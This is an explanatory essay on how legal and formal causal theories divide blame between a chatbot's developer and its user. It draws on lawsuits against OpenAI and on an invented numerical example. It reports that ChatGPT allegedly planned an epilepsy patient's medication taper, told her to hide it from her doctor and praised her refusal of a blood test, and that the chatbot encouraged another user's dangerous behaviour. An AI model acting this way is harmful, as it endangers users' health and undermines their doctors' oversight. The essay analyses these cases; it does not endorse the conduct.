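# Dividing responsibility between an AI model and its user when both contribute to a harm

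## What it means to share blame for a harm

In October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy, sued OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT. They allege that ChatGPT drew up a 25-day plan for Wan to stop taking the seizure medicine lamotrigine, and that stopping contributed to Wan's death in February. If they are right, how should responsibility for the death be divided between the user, who chose to stop, and the model, which supplied the plan?

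EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) reports the parents' account, which includes conduct by both their daughter, Wan, and ChatGPT. Wan was taking 400 milligrams of lamotrigine a day and worried that it affected her speech. She wanted to be more fluent in job interviews because Amazon was eliminating her role. GPT-4o, the model she was using in ChatGPT, allegedly gave her a schedule from January 16 that reduced the dose to zero. Before a doctor's appointment on January 29, ChatGPT allegedly advised her not to mention the taper. She declined a blood test that would have measured her lamotrigine level, and the chatbot praised the decision. OpenAI's spokesman called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said Wan had used an older version that is no longer available, which does not address how to divide responsibility between her and the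 model.

Even the fault in the reply is less obvious than it looks. The drug's US label calls for lowering the dose in stages over at least two weeks, and a 25-day taper is longer than that. The argument for fault may therefore depend less on the speed of the taper than on the fact that no doctor knew about it.

No court has decided how to divide responsibility between an AI model and its user. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) described families in San Francisco who are still finding out whether the law can hold the developer (the company that builds and offers the model) responsible at all. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists have four main tools for the problem. A counterfactual test compares what happened with what would have happened if one party had acted differently. The legal doctrine of proximate cause limits which causes a defendant must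 answer for. Under comparative fault, a jury reduces the damages by the injured person's percentage of the fault. Shapley values, from game theory, split a total among the parties that jointly produced it.

### Cause, responsibility, blame and liability

The word "responsible" covers several relations, and one can hold without another. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates them, drawing on a scheme by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart.

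Causal responsibility is the least demanding kind, since an actor need only be one of the causes of a harm, even if it isn't the main one. Moral responsibility also requires control and knowledge, meaning that the actor behaved voluntarily, without undue pressure, and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. Someone who meets these conditions can fairly be asked for their reasons. Blame further requires that the actor fell short of a duty or standard of care that others could reasonably expect. Legal liability is exposure to a legal sanction, which in a civil lawsuit usually means paying compensation. To establish negligence, the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the harm. Strict product liability requires a defect in the product, but not proof that anyone was careless.

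A patient who stops a medicine on a chatbot's advice is a cause of any harm that results. But she deserves little blame if nobody warned her that stopping was dangerous and a reasonable person would not have known, because she then fails the knowledge condition. A company could owe money under strict liability for a defect even if its engineers took care to avoid it.

The division of blame also depends heavily on the standard of care. Wan's parents argue, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, that ChatGPT was effectively practising medicine without a licence. A reply that would seem merely careless from a friend looks much worse when compared with what a doctor would have said.

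Porter and colleagues hold that an actor can be a candidate for blame or liability only if it has a causal link to the harm, with some complications where an employer answers for an employee. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, depart from this in one situation. They consider systems in which a model decides the cases it is confident about and flags the rest for a human reviewer. Suppose the model gets a case wrong without flagging it, and the reviewer would have made the same mistake, so flagging would have changed nothing. Qi and colleagues still assign responsibility to the model and to whoever designed the flagging mechanism, on the grounds that a responsible system should always consider asking for help.

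The disagreement is over whether responsibility depends on the difference a party made to the outcome or on how it should have behaved. A court awarding damages for negligence has to take the causal view, since the claimant must show that the breach caused the harm. The rule that Qi and colleagues propose makes more sense as a standard for designing systems, where a missing safeguard is worth correcting whether or not it would have changed the outcome in a particular case.

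### Who answers for the model's share

Qi and colleagues list the AI itself among the bearers of responsibility. In a lawsuit, someone else has to bear the AI's share, because an AI system can cause a harm but is not a legal person and can neither owe a duty nor pay. Porter and colleagues conclude that any inquiry into liability or blame must lead back to the people and institutions that build, use or regulate the system. In the chatbot lawsuits, that mostly means the developer, and "the model's share" is shorthand for the developer's share.

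The Wan family's case shows why the shorthand is reasonable. Their complaint is about choices that people at OpenAI made. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* (2026) reports that the complaint alleges the company set a hard limit for copyright but let users override its medical guidance.

A developer might answer that nobody at the company wrote the harmful reply or could have predicted it. Philosophers worry that this leaves a responsibility gap, because the model is not a moral agent and its makers lack the control or knowledge that moral responsibility requires. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026), a philosophy paper that compares chatbots with novels and video games, rejects that defence for chatbots. It argues that a company is morally responsible when use of its chatbot leads to harm, even though it cannot control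 every output, because it keeps some control after release and can monitor how people use the chatbot. The argument seems strongest when a harmful conversation resembles many that the company has already seen, and weaker when the conversation is the first of its kind. It also relies on a deliberately minimal account of moral responsibility, which is enough to show that the company is answerable but not how much blame it deserves.

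The developer and the user are often not the only parties who may share blame. A separate app operator may have built its own product on the developer's model and written the instructions it runs under. Parents may have supervised a child's account, or failed to. A clinician may have missed a warning sign, though a clinician can hardly respond to a taper that the patient conceals. Fortune (2025) reported on a lawsuit whose defendants include Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive; twenty unnamed employees and investors; and Microsoft. The lawsuit alleges that Microsoft approved the release of a more dangerous version of ChatGPT while knowing that OpenAI had cut safety testing short. Third-party victims, the people whom a chatbot's user injures, have usually contributed nothing to the harm.

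When this many parties are involved, the person nearest the accident can end up bearing everyone's share of the blame. Porter and colleagues call this person a "liability sink" and give the example of the safety driver of the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The driver had been negligent, but she alone bore liability, because Uber settled the family's civil case out of court and prosecutors said the company was not criminally liable. In chatbot cases the nearest person is the user, who is often also the one injured or killed, so if the user bears all the blame, the family gets no compensation.

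### Users who harm themselves, users who harm others, and bad advice

The lawsuits fall roughly into three groups, and the user's conduct has a different weight in each.

In self-harm cases, the user intends the harm or comes to intend it during the conversations. One example is *Raine v. OpenAI*, which concerns the suicide of a 16-year-old. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The developer's most obvious defence in such cases is that the user intended the harm. The families answer that the chatbot helped to form or sustain that intention.

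When a user harms someone else, the victim's own behaviour is usually not at issue, and blame is divided between the user and the developer. The lawsuit that Fortune covered was the first to tie a chatbot to a homicide. Edelson PC (2026), a law firm that represents plaintiffs, describes further suits over a shooting by a ChatGPT user. These allege that OpenAI's leadership overruled a recommendation to notify the Canadian police and only deactivated the account. The alleged wrong is the company's failure to act on what it knew, which is separate from anything the chatbot wrote.

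Bad-advice cases involve a user who wants to stay well and trusts a wrong answer. In one such case, reported in Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a Florida pastor named Wan alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led to a delay in seeking care that ended in a massive pulmonary embolism. Intention hardly matters in such cases. The developer will point instead to the user's ordinary carelessness in not checking the answer or not telling a doctor.

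The boundaries between kinds of case are loose. Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, a press release from the plaintiffs' side, attributes Sam Nelson's accidental overdose in May 2025 to medical advice. It also describes ChatGPT encouraging increasingly dangerous behaviour over months, which is closer to the self-harm cases.

### Why joint causes are hard to divide

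Suppose a patient follows a dangerous schedule from a chatbot and hides it from her doctor, who would have stopped it in time. She would have been unhurt if either the chatbot had not given her the schedule or she had told her doctor about it. Each act is therefore a but-for cause, meaning an act without which the harm would not have happened. If we attribute the whole harm to each act on that basis, the shares add up to 200 percent.

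Now suppose that either act alone would have been enough to cause the harm. Two people, unknown to each other, each put a lethal dose of poison in the same cup. The drinker would have died even if one of them had not acted, so neither act is a but-for cause. The same arithmetic then assigns each person zero percent of the responsibility, even though both poisoned the cup and the drinker died.

Porter and colleagues avoid the second result with a more inclusive test of causation. An act counts as a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm. Each poisoner's act passes, since one lethal dose and a drinker are sufficient for a death, and the set is no longer sufficient without the dose. But the test doesn't measure how much each cause contributed, so a court that wanted percentages would need another method to set them.

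Chatbot cases add two complications. First, a bad reply or a careless user typically makes an injury more likely without guaranteeing it. Second, the reply can influence what the user does. If ChatGPT did advise Wan to hide the taper from her doctor, then the concealment that a defendant would call her carelessness was partly a result of that advice.

### A running example with invented numbers

A small example lets us try the different methods on the same facts. Its numbers are invented and don't describe any real medicine, model or lawsuit.

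A user asks a chatbot how to stop a medicine. A careful user checks the answer with a doctor and watches for symptoms, while a careless user does neither. A safe reply warns that stopping can be dangerous and directs the user to the prescriber. An unsafe reply gives a schedule and no warning. The example treats the user's care and the model's reply as independent, which sets aside the influence of one on the other. The chance of a serious injury is then:

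| | Safe reply | Unsafe reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Careful user | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Careless user | 0.10 | 0.60 |

In the case to be decided, the user was careless, the AI model's reply was unsafe, and an injury occurred. The damages are $1,000,000 before any division.

Some risk remains even when both parties do well, and the excess risk of a failure is whatever it adds to that 0.02:

- Careless user alone: 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08
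- Unsafe reply alone: 0.20 − 0.02 = 0.18
- Both together: 0.60 − 0.02 = 0.58

Qi and colleagues similarly subtract the probability of a bad outcome under a reference action from its probability under the action taken, and call the difference blameworthiness. "Excess risk" is the safer name here, because a rise in risk does not by itself show that anyone breached a duty.

The separate excess risks add up to 0.08 + 0.18 = 0.26, but the joint excess risk is 0.58, which is 0.32 higher. The gap arises because each party's care is a safeguard against the other's failure, and when both fail, neither safeguard is there. A careful user takes the bad schedule to a doctor, who may catch the error, and a safe reply may warn a careless user in time.

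Among 1,000 careless users who received the unsafe reply, we would expect 600 injuries. About 20 would be expected without either failure, 80 more correspond to the user's carelessness alone, and 180 more to the unsafe reply alone. The remaining 320 occur only when both failures are present, so the user and the developer can each correctly say that these injuries would not have occurred without the other's failure.

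## Counterfactual tests: would the harm have happened anyway?

In a negligence case, a court usually begins with the but-for test and asks whether the injury would have happened anyway. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2018), the computer scientist Joseph Halpern calls it perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort cases, which are civil claims for wrongful injury. Applying it to a chatbot case means imagining the same user getting a safe reply instead of the unsafe one and judging whether she would still have been harmed.

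The but-for test fails when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the harm, as with the two poisoners. In Halpern's version, lightning strikes a forest just as an arsonist drops a match. Either would have started the fire alone, so neither is a but-for cause of it.

The but-for test also fails in cases philosophers call preemption, where one cause produces an outcome before another can. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. Her throw fails the but-for test because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later. Chatbot cases can have the same structure. Suppose a user is hurt by following a chatbot's bad schedule, but if the chatbot had refused, she would have followed an identical one that was open but unread in another browser tab. The chatbot's schedule hurt her, yet it isn't a but-for cause of her injury.

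### Necessary parts of a sufficient set

Porter and colleagues adopt a more inclusive test, which lawyers call the NESS test, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Hart and Tony Honoré described it first, and the legal scholar Richard Wright worked it out in detail. The arsonist's match, the lightning and each poisoner's act all pass it.

The difficulty is defining "sufficient". Halpern discusses a case in which Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison can work. David's shot killed her, but the poisoned tea and her drinking it still look like a sufficient set of conditions for her death, which would make Claire's poisoning a cause too. Wright answers that the set must also include Pamela being alive when the poison takes effect. Halpern objects that the set is just as sufficient without that condition, since Pamela dies either way.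 And if we start adding conditions, we may also need to add that she was not immune to the poison and that nobody had given her an antidote.

An earlier paper by Halpern, *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), proposes a repair, under which a set of events is sufficient, relative to a given causal model, if fixing those events brings about the outcome whatever the background conditions. According to *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020), Wright opposes counterfactual analyses and distrusts their equations, but the equations can express the NESS test without committing anyone to the counterfactual approach. That seems right, and it matters for chatbots, where a bad reply and a careless user are rarely sufficient for an injury unless we also specify something about the user's vulnerability.

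### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl define causes inside a structural causal model, which is a set of variables with equations for how each depends on the others. The model of the forest fire has three variables. L is 1 if lightning strikes, M is 1 if the arsonist drops a match, and F is 1 if the forest burns. If the wood is dry and either source is enough, the equation is F = max(L, M). If the wood is so wet that the fire needs both, it is F = min(L, M). To find out what would have happened without the match, we set M to 0, leave the other equations alone and solve again.

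In slightly simplified form, an event X is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- X and the outcome both happened.
- There is some setting of the other variables, called a contingency, under which the outcome depends on X. Changing X removes the outcome. Leaving X as it was preserves the outcome, even if we return events on the path between them to their actual values.
- X has no superfluous parts, so "dropping a match and sneezing" doesn't qualify.

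In the dry forest, L and M are both 1. To test whether the lightning is a cause, we choose the contingency in which nobody drops a match, so M = 0. Then F = max(1, 0) = 1 with the lightning and F = max(0, 0) = 0 without it. The fire depends on the lightning under that contingency, so the lightning is a cause, and the same argument works for the match. In the wet forest we need no contingency, because removing the lightning alone gives F = min(0, 1) = 0.

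To handle preemption, a causal model needs extra variables for whose rock hits the bottle. Billy's throw matters only if we suppose that Suzy didn't throw. But Billy's rock did not in fact hit the bottle, and if we hold that fact fixed, the bottle survives even though he throws, so his throw fails the second condition. Without the variables for the hits, the causal model can't distinguish Suzy's throw from Billy's, and both count as causes. Likewise, the unread browser tab is ruled out as a cause only if the causal model records which schedule the user followed.

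Whether one party's action counts as a cause also depends on what the other party could have done. In Halpern's reworking of an example from Wright, one defendant discharges 15 units of effluent and another discharges 13, when 14 are enough to cause injury. If the first defendant could only have discharged 15 units or none, the second defendant's 13 units are not a cause. If the first could also have discharged 4 units, the second's 13 are a cause, because 4 units alone would do no harm but the combined 17 would.

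Halpern counts this dependence on the causal model as an advantage, because the parties can argue openly about which model fits the facts better. In a lawsuit, however, each side's expert can also manipulate the model. One refinement ranks situations by how normal they are and excludes far-fetched contingencies, but Halpern admits that a modeller with enough freedom over the ranking can make almost any cause disappear.

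### Degrees of responsibility and blame

The tests so far classify an act only as a cause or not a cause. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2018) adds degrees of responsibility. A cause has degree 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on that cause. An act that is not a cause has degree 0.

Suppose a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. One voter's choice becomes decisive only after five others switch, which makes the count 6–5, so each of the 11 has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the actual count is 6–5, nobody needs to switch, so each of the six winning voters has degree 1. In the forest fire, the match and the lightning each have degree 1/2 when the wood is dry and 1 when it is wet.

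Halpern concedes that the formula is naive. One alternative would make responsibility fall faster, as 1/2^k, and another would weight the variables. Halpern cites some experimental evidence that people assign responsibility in roughly this way, although later work suggests that they also consider how many different ways an act could have been decisive.

Degree of responsibility assumes that we know all the facts. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame is the average degree of responsibility across the situations that the agent considered possible, weighted by their probabilities. In their example, only one of the ten marksmen in a firing squad has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. After the prisoner dies, the marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the other nine have 0. If each marksman thinks that all ten are equally likely to have the live bullets,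 each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

An agent's degree of blame can depend on which beliefs are used to calculate it. If a doctor gives a drug without knowing that it endangers people with high blood pressure, the doctor's degree of blame is 0 based on what the doctor believed, but may be close to 1 based on what the doctor should have known from the medical literature. Halpern notes that different legal theories have used the agent's actual beliefs, the beliefs the agent ought to have had, and what the agent knew after the event. A developer's degree of blame for a dangerous reply would similarly depend on whether we count only the failures its staff had noticed or also those that reasonable testing would have found.

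Lawyers have not adopted these measures. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, describes an application to the British case of Baby P., who died after abuse and neglect that social services and an examining doctor had missed. The application used a causal model to set out what each party knew and to try to quantify their blame. Chockler accepts that the legal system does not share the structural definitions, and offers the method to guide an inquiry.

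### The probability of necessity

In the running example we know that the user was careless, the reply was unsafe and an injury followed. We don't know whether this particular user would have escaped injury if one of those things had been different. The probability of necessity is the chance that a harm which occurred would not have occurred without a given act. Under the assumptions discussed below, it is the excess risk divided by the actual risk:

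- Unsafe reply: (0.60 − 0.10) / 0.60 = 83 percent
- Careless user: (0.60 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 67 percent

The usual standard of proof in a civil case is "more likely than not", or above 50 percent. Both acts meet that standard, so a court that accepted these numbers could find that each was a but-for cause of the harm.

The formula assumes no confounding, meaning that users who got unsafe replies were otherwise like those who got safe ones. Real chat logs may violate this, because a user who keeps rephrasing a question until the chatbot gives her a schedule may be more determined to stop the medicine anyway. The difference in injury rates would then exaggerate the effect of the reply. The formula also assumes monotonicity, meaning that an unsafe reply never protects anyone who would have been injured after a safe one. That could fail too, if a few users would have ignored the warning and stopped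 overnight, but the bad schedule slowed them down.

If we keep the first assumption but drop monotonicity, the results become lower bounds. *Probabilities of Causation* (2013), by Jin Tian and Pearl, shows that the probability of necessity is then at least 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the relative risk. The unsafe reply multiplies the careless user's risk by 6, so its probability of necessity is at least 83 percent. Carelessness multiplies the risk by 3, so its probability of necessity is at least 67 percent. Any act that more than doubles the risk therefore passes the civil standard. An act that raises the risk by less might still pass, but we couldn't prove it from the risk figures alone.

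The probabilities can also be interpreted in two ways. A risk of 0.60 might mean that 60 percent of users are vulnerable enough to get hurt, and each user's outcome is already determined. Or it might mean that each user has a 60 percent chance of getting hurt, with nothing about her determining the outcome. Watson and Beckers (2026) analyze the second possibility in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*. If there are no hidden variables, the probability of necessity is the chance of no injury under the alternative, which is 0.90 for the unsafe reply and 0.80 for carelessness.

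These figures are higher than 83 and 67 percent because they don't treat the injury as evidence that the user was vulnerable. If vulnerability is fixed, a user who got hurt is more likely to have been vulnerable, and so more likely to have been hurt even with a safe reply. If the outcome was pure chance, her injury is no evidence of how she would have fared otherwise. Watson and Beckers also consider a mixture, in which people differ in hidden ways, chance plays a part, and the act never lowers anyone's risk. Their formula then gives 83 to 97 percent for the reply and 67 to 89 percent for carelessness. In this example, the philosophical disagreement about chance changes the percentages but not who passes the civil test.

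Confounding is a bigger problem. Watson and Beckers tested this using data from JOBS II, a randomised trial of a job-search programme, and hid the participants' initial depression from the analysis. Without further assumptions, the bounds on the probability of necessity covered almost the whole range from 0 to 1. Assuming a limit on how strongly the hidden factor could affect who received the treatment made the interval about 40 percent narrower, but Watson and Beckers warn that the interval may miss the true value if that limit is wrong. An expert witness with only chat logs and injury reports may face the same problem.

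### Expected responsibility in the running example

To calculate the degree of responsibility, we need to know which combinations of conduct would have injured each user. Suppose that every user has one fixed threshold of vulnerability between 0 and 1, that the thresholds run evenly over that range, and that an injury occurs whenever the risk in the table of the running example exceeds the threshold. Then 1,000 careless users who receive the unsafe reply divide as follows:

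| Threshold | Users | What is enough for an injury | Degree for the reply | Degree for carelessness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.02 | 20 | Neither failure needed | 0 | 0 |
| 0.02 to 0.10 | 80 | Either failure alone | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | 100 | The unsafe reply alone | 1 | 0 |
| 0.20 to 0.60 | 400 | Only both together | 1 | 1 |
| Above 0.60 | 400 | No injury occurs | 0 | 0 |

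In the earlier count, 320 injuries required both failures, and in this one 400 do. The earlier count assumed no overlap between the 80 users whom carelessness alone would injure and the 180 whom the unsafe reply alone would injure. With a single threshold, the 80 are among the 180, so more of the injuries require both failures. The risks are the same in either case, so we couldn't determine from risk data which count is right.

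The expected degree of responsibility before the event is 0.08 × 1/2 + 0.10 + 0.40 = 0.54 for the model and 0.08 × 1/2 + 0.40 = 0.44 for the user. Once we know that an injury occurred, we drop the last row and divide by 0.60, which gives 0.90 for the model and 0.73 for the user. The 0.90 matches Watson and Beckers' figure for the reply only by coincidence. The figures from before the event are relevant to someone deciding how to act, and the later ones to a court, since it deals with an injury that has already happened.

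All four figures are based on knowledge of both failures, which the user may not have had. If she reasonably believed the reply was safe, from her point of view carelessness would raise the risk only from 0.02 to 0.10, and her degree of blame before the event would be 0.08 instead of 0.44. I expect this to be one of the most contested points in a bad-advice case, because the developer will say the user knew chatbots make mistakes.

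The 0.90 and 0.73 add up to 1.63. The total can exceed 1 because degree of responsibility measures how close an act was to being decisive, and several acts can be decisive at once. For the 400 users for whom both failures were necessary, each failure has a degree of 1, so the total for each injury is 2. Likewise, the degrees of the six winning voters in the 6–5 election add up to 6.

A court therefore can't multiply these figures by the damages. If the damages were $1,000,000, it would charge the developer $900,000 and also deduct $730,000 for the user's conduct. Rescaling the figures to add up to one would make the developer's share 55 percent, or about $551,000. The same method gives about $556,000 for the 83 and 67 percent, and about $529,000 for Watson and Beckers' 0.90 and 0.80. These amounts are close, but nothing in the definitions justifies the rescaling. It also assigns all of the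 damages to the two failures, although 20 of every 600 injuries would have happened without either. Shapley values don't need rescaling because they add up to the total by construction.

Percentages of causation and blame could differ, so a jury that divides fault may not be following causal contribution at all. In an experiment reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants rated an AI higher than a human for causing an outcome (73 against 60 on average) but gave them similar ratings for blame (65 against 62). These comparisons varied strongly across the three versions of the scenario.

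### Blame discounted by cost

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, begin with the increase in probability. Let a be the action taken and a′ an alternative. The difference is

δ = max(0, P(harm if a) − P(harm if a′)).

They then reduce δ if the alternative, a′, would have had a higher cost for the agent. They multiply δ by (N − extra cost of a′)/N, where N is larger than any of the costs, and a larger N makes the reduction smaller. An agent's overall blameworthiness is the highest value among all the available alternatives. The discount is meant for cases such as Bob's, who could have saved Tom only by dying himself. Tom died because Bob did not act, but few people would blame Bob for it.

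In the running example, δ is 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50 for the unsafe reply and 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 for the user's carelessness. Suppose seeing a doctor would cost the user the equivalent of $200. With N at $1,000, the multiplier is 0.8 and the user's blameworthiness falls to 0.32. With N at $400, it falls to 0.20. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that the size of the discount is somewhat subjective. A safe reply costs almost nothing to write, so the developer's blameworthiness would stay close to 0.50, though the developer could argue that a more cautious chatbot is less useful to everyone else.

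Unlike the purely causal measures, the cost discount accounts for the fact that a patient who can't afford a doctor is less to blame for not seeing one. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also reject an agent's own estimate of the probabilities when it was unreasonable. For example, a drunk driver isn't excused because he believed an accident was unlikely, nor is a doctor who didn't know about a printed warning.

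Their measure leaves out intention, which they define separately. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action been unable to affect that outcome. Under this definition, someone who takes an overdose in order to die intends the death, but a user who stops a medicine to speak more fluently does not intend a seizure.

Blame is harder to assign in groups. Suppose many fishermen overfish until the stock collapses, and each justifiably believes that the others will overfish anyway. Changing one person's catch would make almost no difference, so each fisherman's blameworthiness may be far below an equal share. But the group, treated as a single agent, has a blameworthiness close to 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that Chockler and Halpern's measures could help to distribute the group's blame, but leave the method to further research. The same gap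 between individual and group blame would appear if a developer and an app operator each used the other's carelessness as an excuse.

### A framework for people who work with AI

Qi and colleagues build on this measure for systems in which an AI decides some cases and flags others for a person. They compare each error with what would have happened if the person had decided alone:

- If the person alone would have avoided the error, it is avoidable, and responsibility goes to the AI and whoever designed the flagging mechanism.
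- If the person alone would have made the same error and the AI did not flag the case, the error is inevitable and unflagged. Responsibility again goes to the AI and the designer.
- If the person alone would have made the same error and the AI did flag the case, the error is inevitable and flagged, and the person bears the responsibility.

Qi and colleagues' first case study used essays by American eighth-graders on whether computers benefit society. Two people had originally graded each essay from 1 to 6. The researchers replaced one grader with GPT-4, added its score to the remaining human's, and compared the totals with the reference scores. Agreement, measured by quadratic weighted kappa (1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance), was 0.478. They took 1 − 0.478 = 0.522 as the system's degree of blameworthiness. That number is hard to interpret because their definition requires the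 probability of a bad outcome, whereas kappa measures agreement. They also don't divide the 0.522 between GPT-4 and the human grader.

The second study does sort individual errors, using 5,863 chest X-rays labelled as pneumonia or normal. A simple neural network made the diagnosis when it was confident and passed uncertain cases to a stronger network, ResNet-18, which stood in for the doctor. The F1 score, an accuracy measure that reflects both missed cases and false alarms, fell from 0.896 with the "doctor" alone to 0.831 with the combined system. There were 73 avoidable errors, 83 inevitable errors that the AI had not flagged and 2 that it had flagged.

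Under the framework, the AI and its designer are responsible for 156 of the 158 errors and the doctor for 2. A but-for test would give a very different result, since 83 of those 156 errors would have happened even if the doctor had made every decision. In those 83 cases, more than half of the AI side's total, the AI is criticized for behavior that made no difference to the diagnosis. Because the "doctor" was another neural network, the study doesn't show how real doctors respond to flagged cases, including whether a wrong suggestion from the AI would mislead them.

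The rule for flagged inevitable errors looks weak to me because it makes the human responsible precisely when the case was beyond their ability. A doctor who misreads an ambiguous X-ray despite taking proper care has caused the wrong diagnosis but has not breached any duty. The rule also rewards excessive flagging. If a designer set the thresholds so that the AI flagged every case, every inevitable error would become the doctor's responsibility, without any improvement in the diagnoses. The doctor would then be the "liability sink" that Porter and colleagues describe.

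A better rule would make the reviewer responsible only if a reasonably careful person, with the same time and information, would have caught the error. This matters for chatbots because a line such as "check with your doctor" resembles a flag. If it were enough to transfer responsibility, a developer could attach it to every dangerous schedule. A careful user in the running example who gets a safe reply still faces a 2 percent risk of injury, and it would also be odd to blame her if she is injured, since neither party has failed.

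### When several parties act under uncertainty

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) extends the NESS idea to situations where several parties choose strategies and chance affects the result. A party bears responsibility if some group's strategies would guarantee the harm with that party included, but not without it.

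If this test were applied strictly, no one in the running example would be responsible. Even a careless user and an unsafe reply together produce an injury only 60 percent of the time, so no group guarantees it. Mu and Najib therefore add a numerical version, based on how much each party's conduct raises the probability of harm. When they calculate the effect of one party's strategy, they assume the parties outside the group do whatever would make the harm least likely.

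In one example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction. Each might fail to stop even if it brakes, with a probability of 0.2 for the first car and 0.6 for the second. Neither brakes, and they crash. If both had braked, the chance of a crash would still have been 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, which leaves 1 − 0.12 = 0.88 to attribute to the cars. The first car's degree of responsibility is 0.64 and the second's is 0.24. The first car's is higher because braking would have been more likely to stop it and prevent the crash.

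This method helps with the problems above in two ways. Mu and Najib use Shapley values to divide the total, so the degrees add up to a definite amount, and they exclude the risk that nobody could have removed. For the careless user and the unsafe reply, the total would be 0.60 − 0.02 = 0.58, provided that care and a safe reply are the best the two parties could have done. If the chatbot could also have alerted a doctor, the lowest achievable risk might be below 0.02, and the total would be larger.

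## Proximate cause: when the user's own act ends the developer's liability

In the running example, the unsafe reply and the user's carelessness both passed the but-for test, but that alone would not make the developer liable. The but-for consequences of any act continue indefinitely, and legal liability for them ends at some point.

Open Casebook's *Proximate Cause (Scope of Responsibility)*, a chapter of a free law textbook, illustrates this with a driver, Dante, who carelessly backs into Priscilla's Porsche. Dante owes her for the car, and perhaps for the wages she loses because she can't get to work. Priscilla is a trauma surgeon, and while she waits for a taxi, a less experienced doctor treats one of her patients, who dies. The patient might have lived if Dante had looked in the mirror, but it is doubtful that he should have to pay for the death.

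Lawyers call this limit proximate cause. The name is misleading because the defendant's act is often not the nearest cause of the harm, and because the issue is whether the defendant should be liable for a harm that the act did cause. The Restatement (Third) of Torts uses "scope of liability" instead, and Garmisa (2021), in *Court splits on rescue doctrine*, notes that it criticises the older phrase as a "poor one". The Restatements are summaries of American law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. They are not binding, but courts often adopt them.

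### The last step in a negligence case

To win a negligence claim, the claimant has to prove, in order, a duty of care, a breach of that duty, factual causation and proximate cause. In *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, Ayanian writes that the California test for factual causation is whether the breach was a "substantial factor" in the harm. Ayanian expects the negligence claims against OpenAI to depend on causation.

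This last step is all-or-nothing for each harm. If the user's own act ends the developer's liability, the developer owes nothing, even though its degree of responsibility in the running example was 0.90. Otherwise, the whole $1,000,000 stays in dispute, and any percentage reduction for the user's carelessness comes afterwards. A court can hold the developer liable for one harm and not for another, as with the Porsche and the patient.

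Whether a judge or a jury decides proximate cause also matters. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a suicide case discussed below, the California Court of Appeal held that proximate cause is in the first instance a question of law and goes to a jury only when the evidence supports conflicting conclusions. A developer can therefore win without a trial if it persuades a judge that the user's act ended the developer's liability.

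### Foreseeable events and the risks that made the conduct careless

Under the older test, a later event doesn't relieve a careless defendant of liability if the defendant could reasonably have foreseen it or if it was a normal part of the risk the defendant created. Section 29 of the Restatement (Third) replaces this with a risk standard, under which a defendant is liable only for "harms that result from the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious". To apply it, we list the dangers that made the conduct careless and check whether they include the harm that occurred.

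The two tests usually agree, but they can give different results. Suppose the user in the running example reads the unsafe schedule on her phone while walking downstairs, trips and breaks her wrist. She would not have been looking at her phone at that moment without the reply, and a fall is a foreseeable result of reading a phone on the stairs. But the reply was unsafe because stopping the medicine could injure her, not because she might trip while reading it. The risk standard therefore easily excludes the broken wrist, while a lawyer using the foreseeability test would have to argue about how much detail the developer needed to foresee.

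Section 34 applies the same standard when someone else's act, or a force of nature, comes between the defendant's conduct and the harm. In *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort*, Goldberg and Zipursky (2009) give the example of a train engineer who neglects to sound the horn at a crossing, where an inattentive driver pulls onto the tracks and dies. Courts once looked for the "final" cause of an accident and would have said that the driver caused his own death. Under section 34, the engineer is still liable, because a horn exists to alert inattentive drivers. The jury then divides the fault. The result is the same if a second careless motorist pushes a stopped car into the train's path.

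Now suppose that a manufacturing defect makes a car stall on the tracks. The train's engineer has plenty of time to stop but runs the car down with intent to kill. The car's maker is not liable for the resulting death. Goldberg and Zipursky read section 34 to mean that the engineer's malice matters only because it was unpredictable, so the maker would also escape liability if a sinkhole had swallowed the car.

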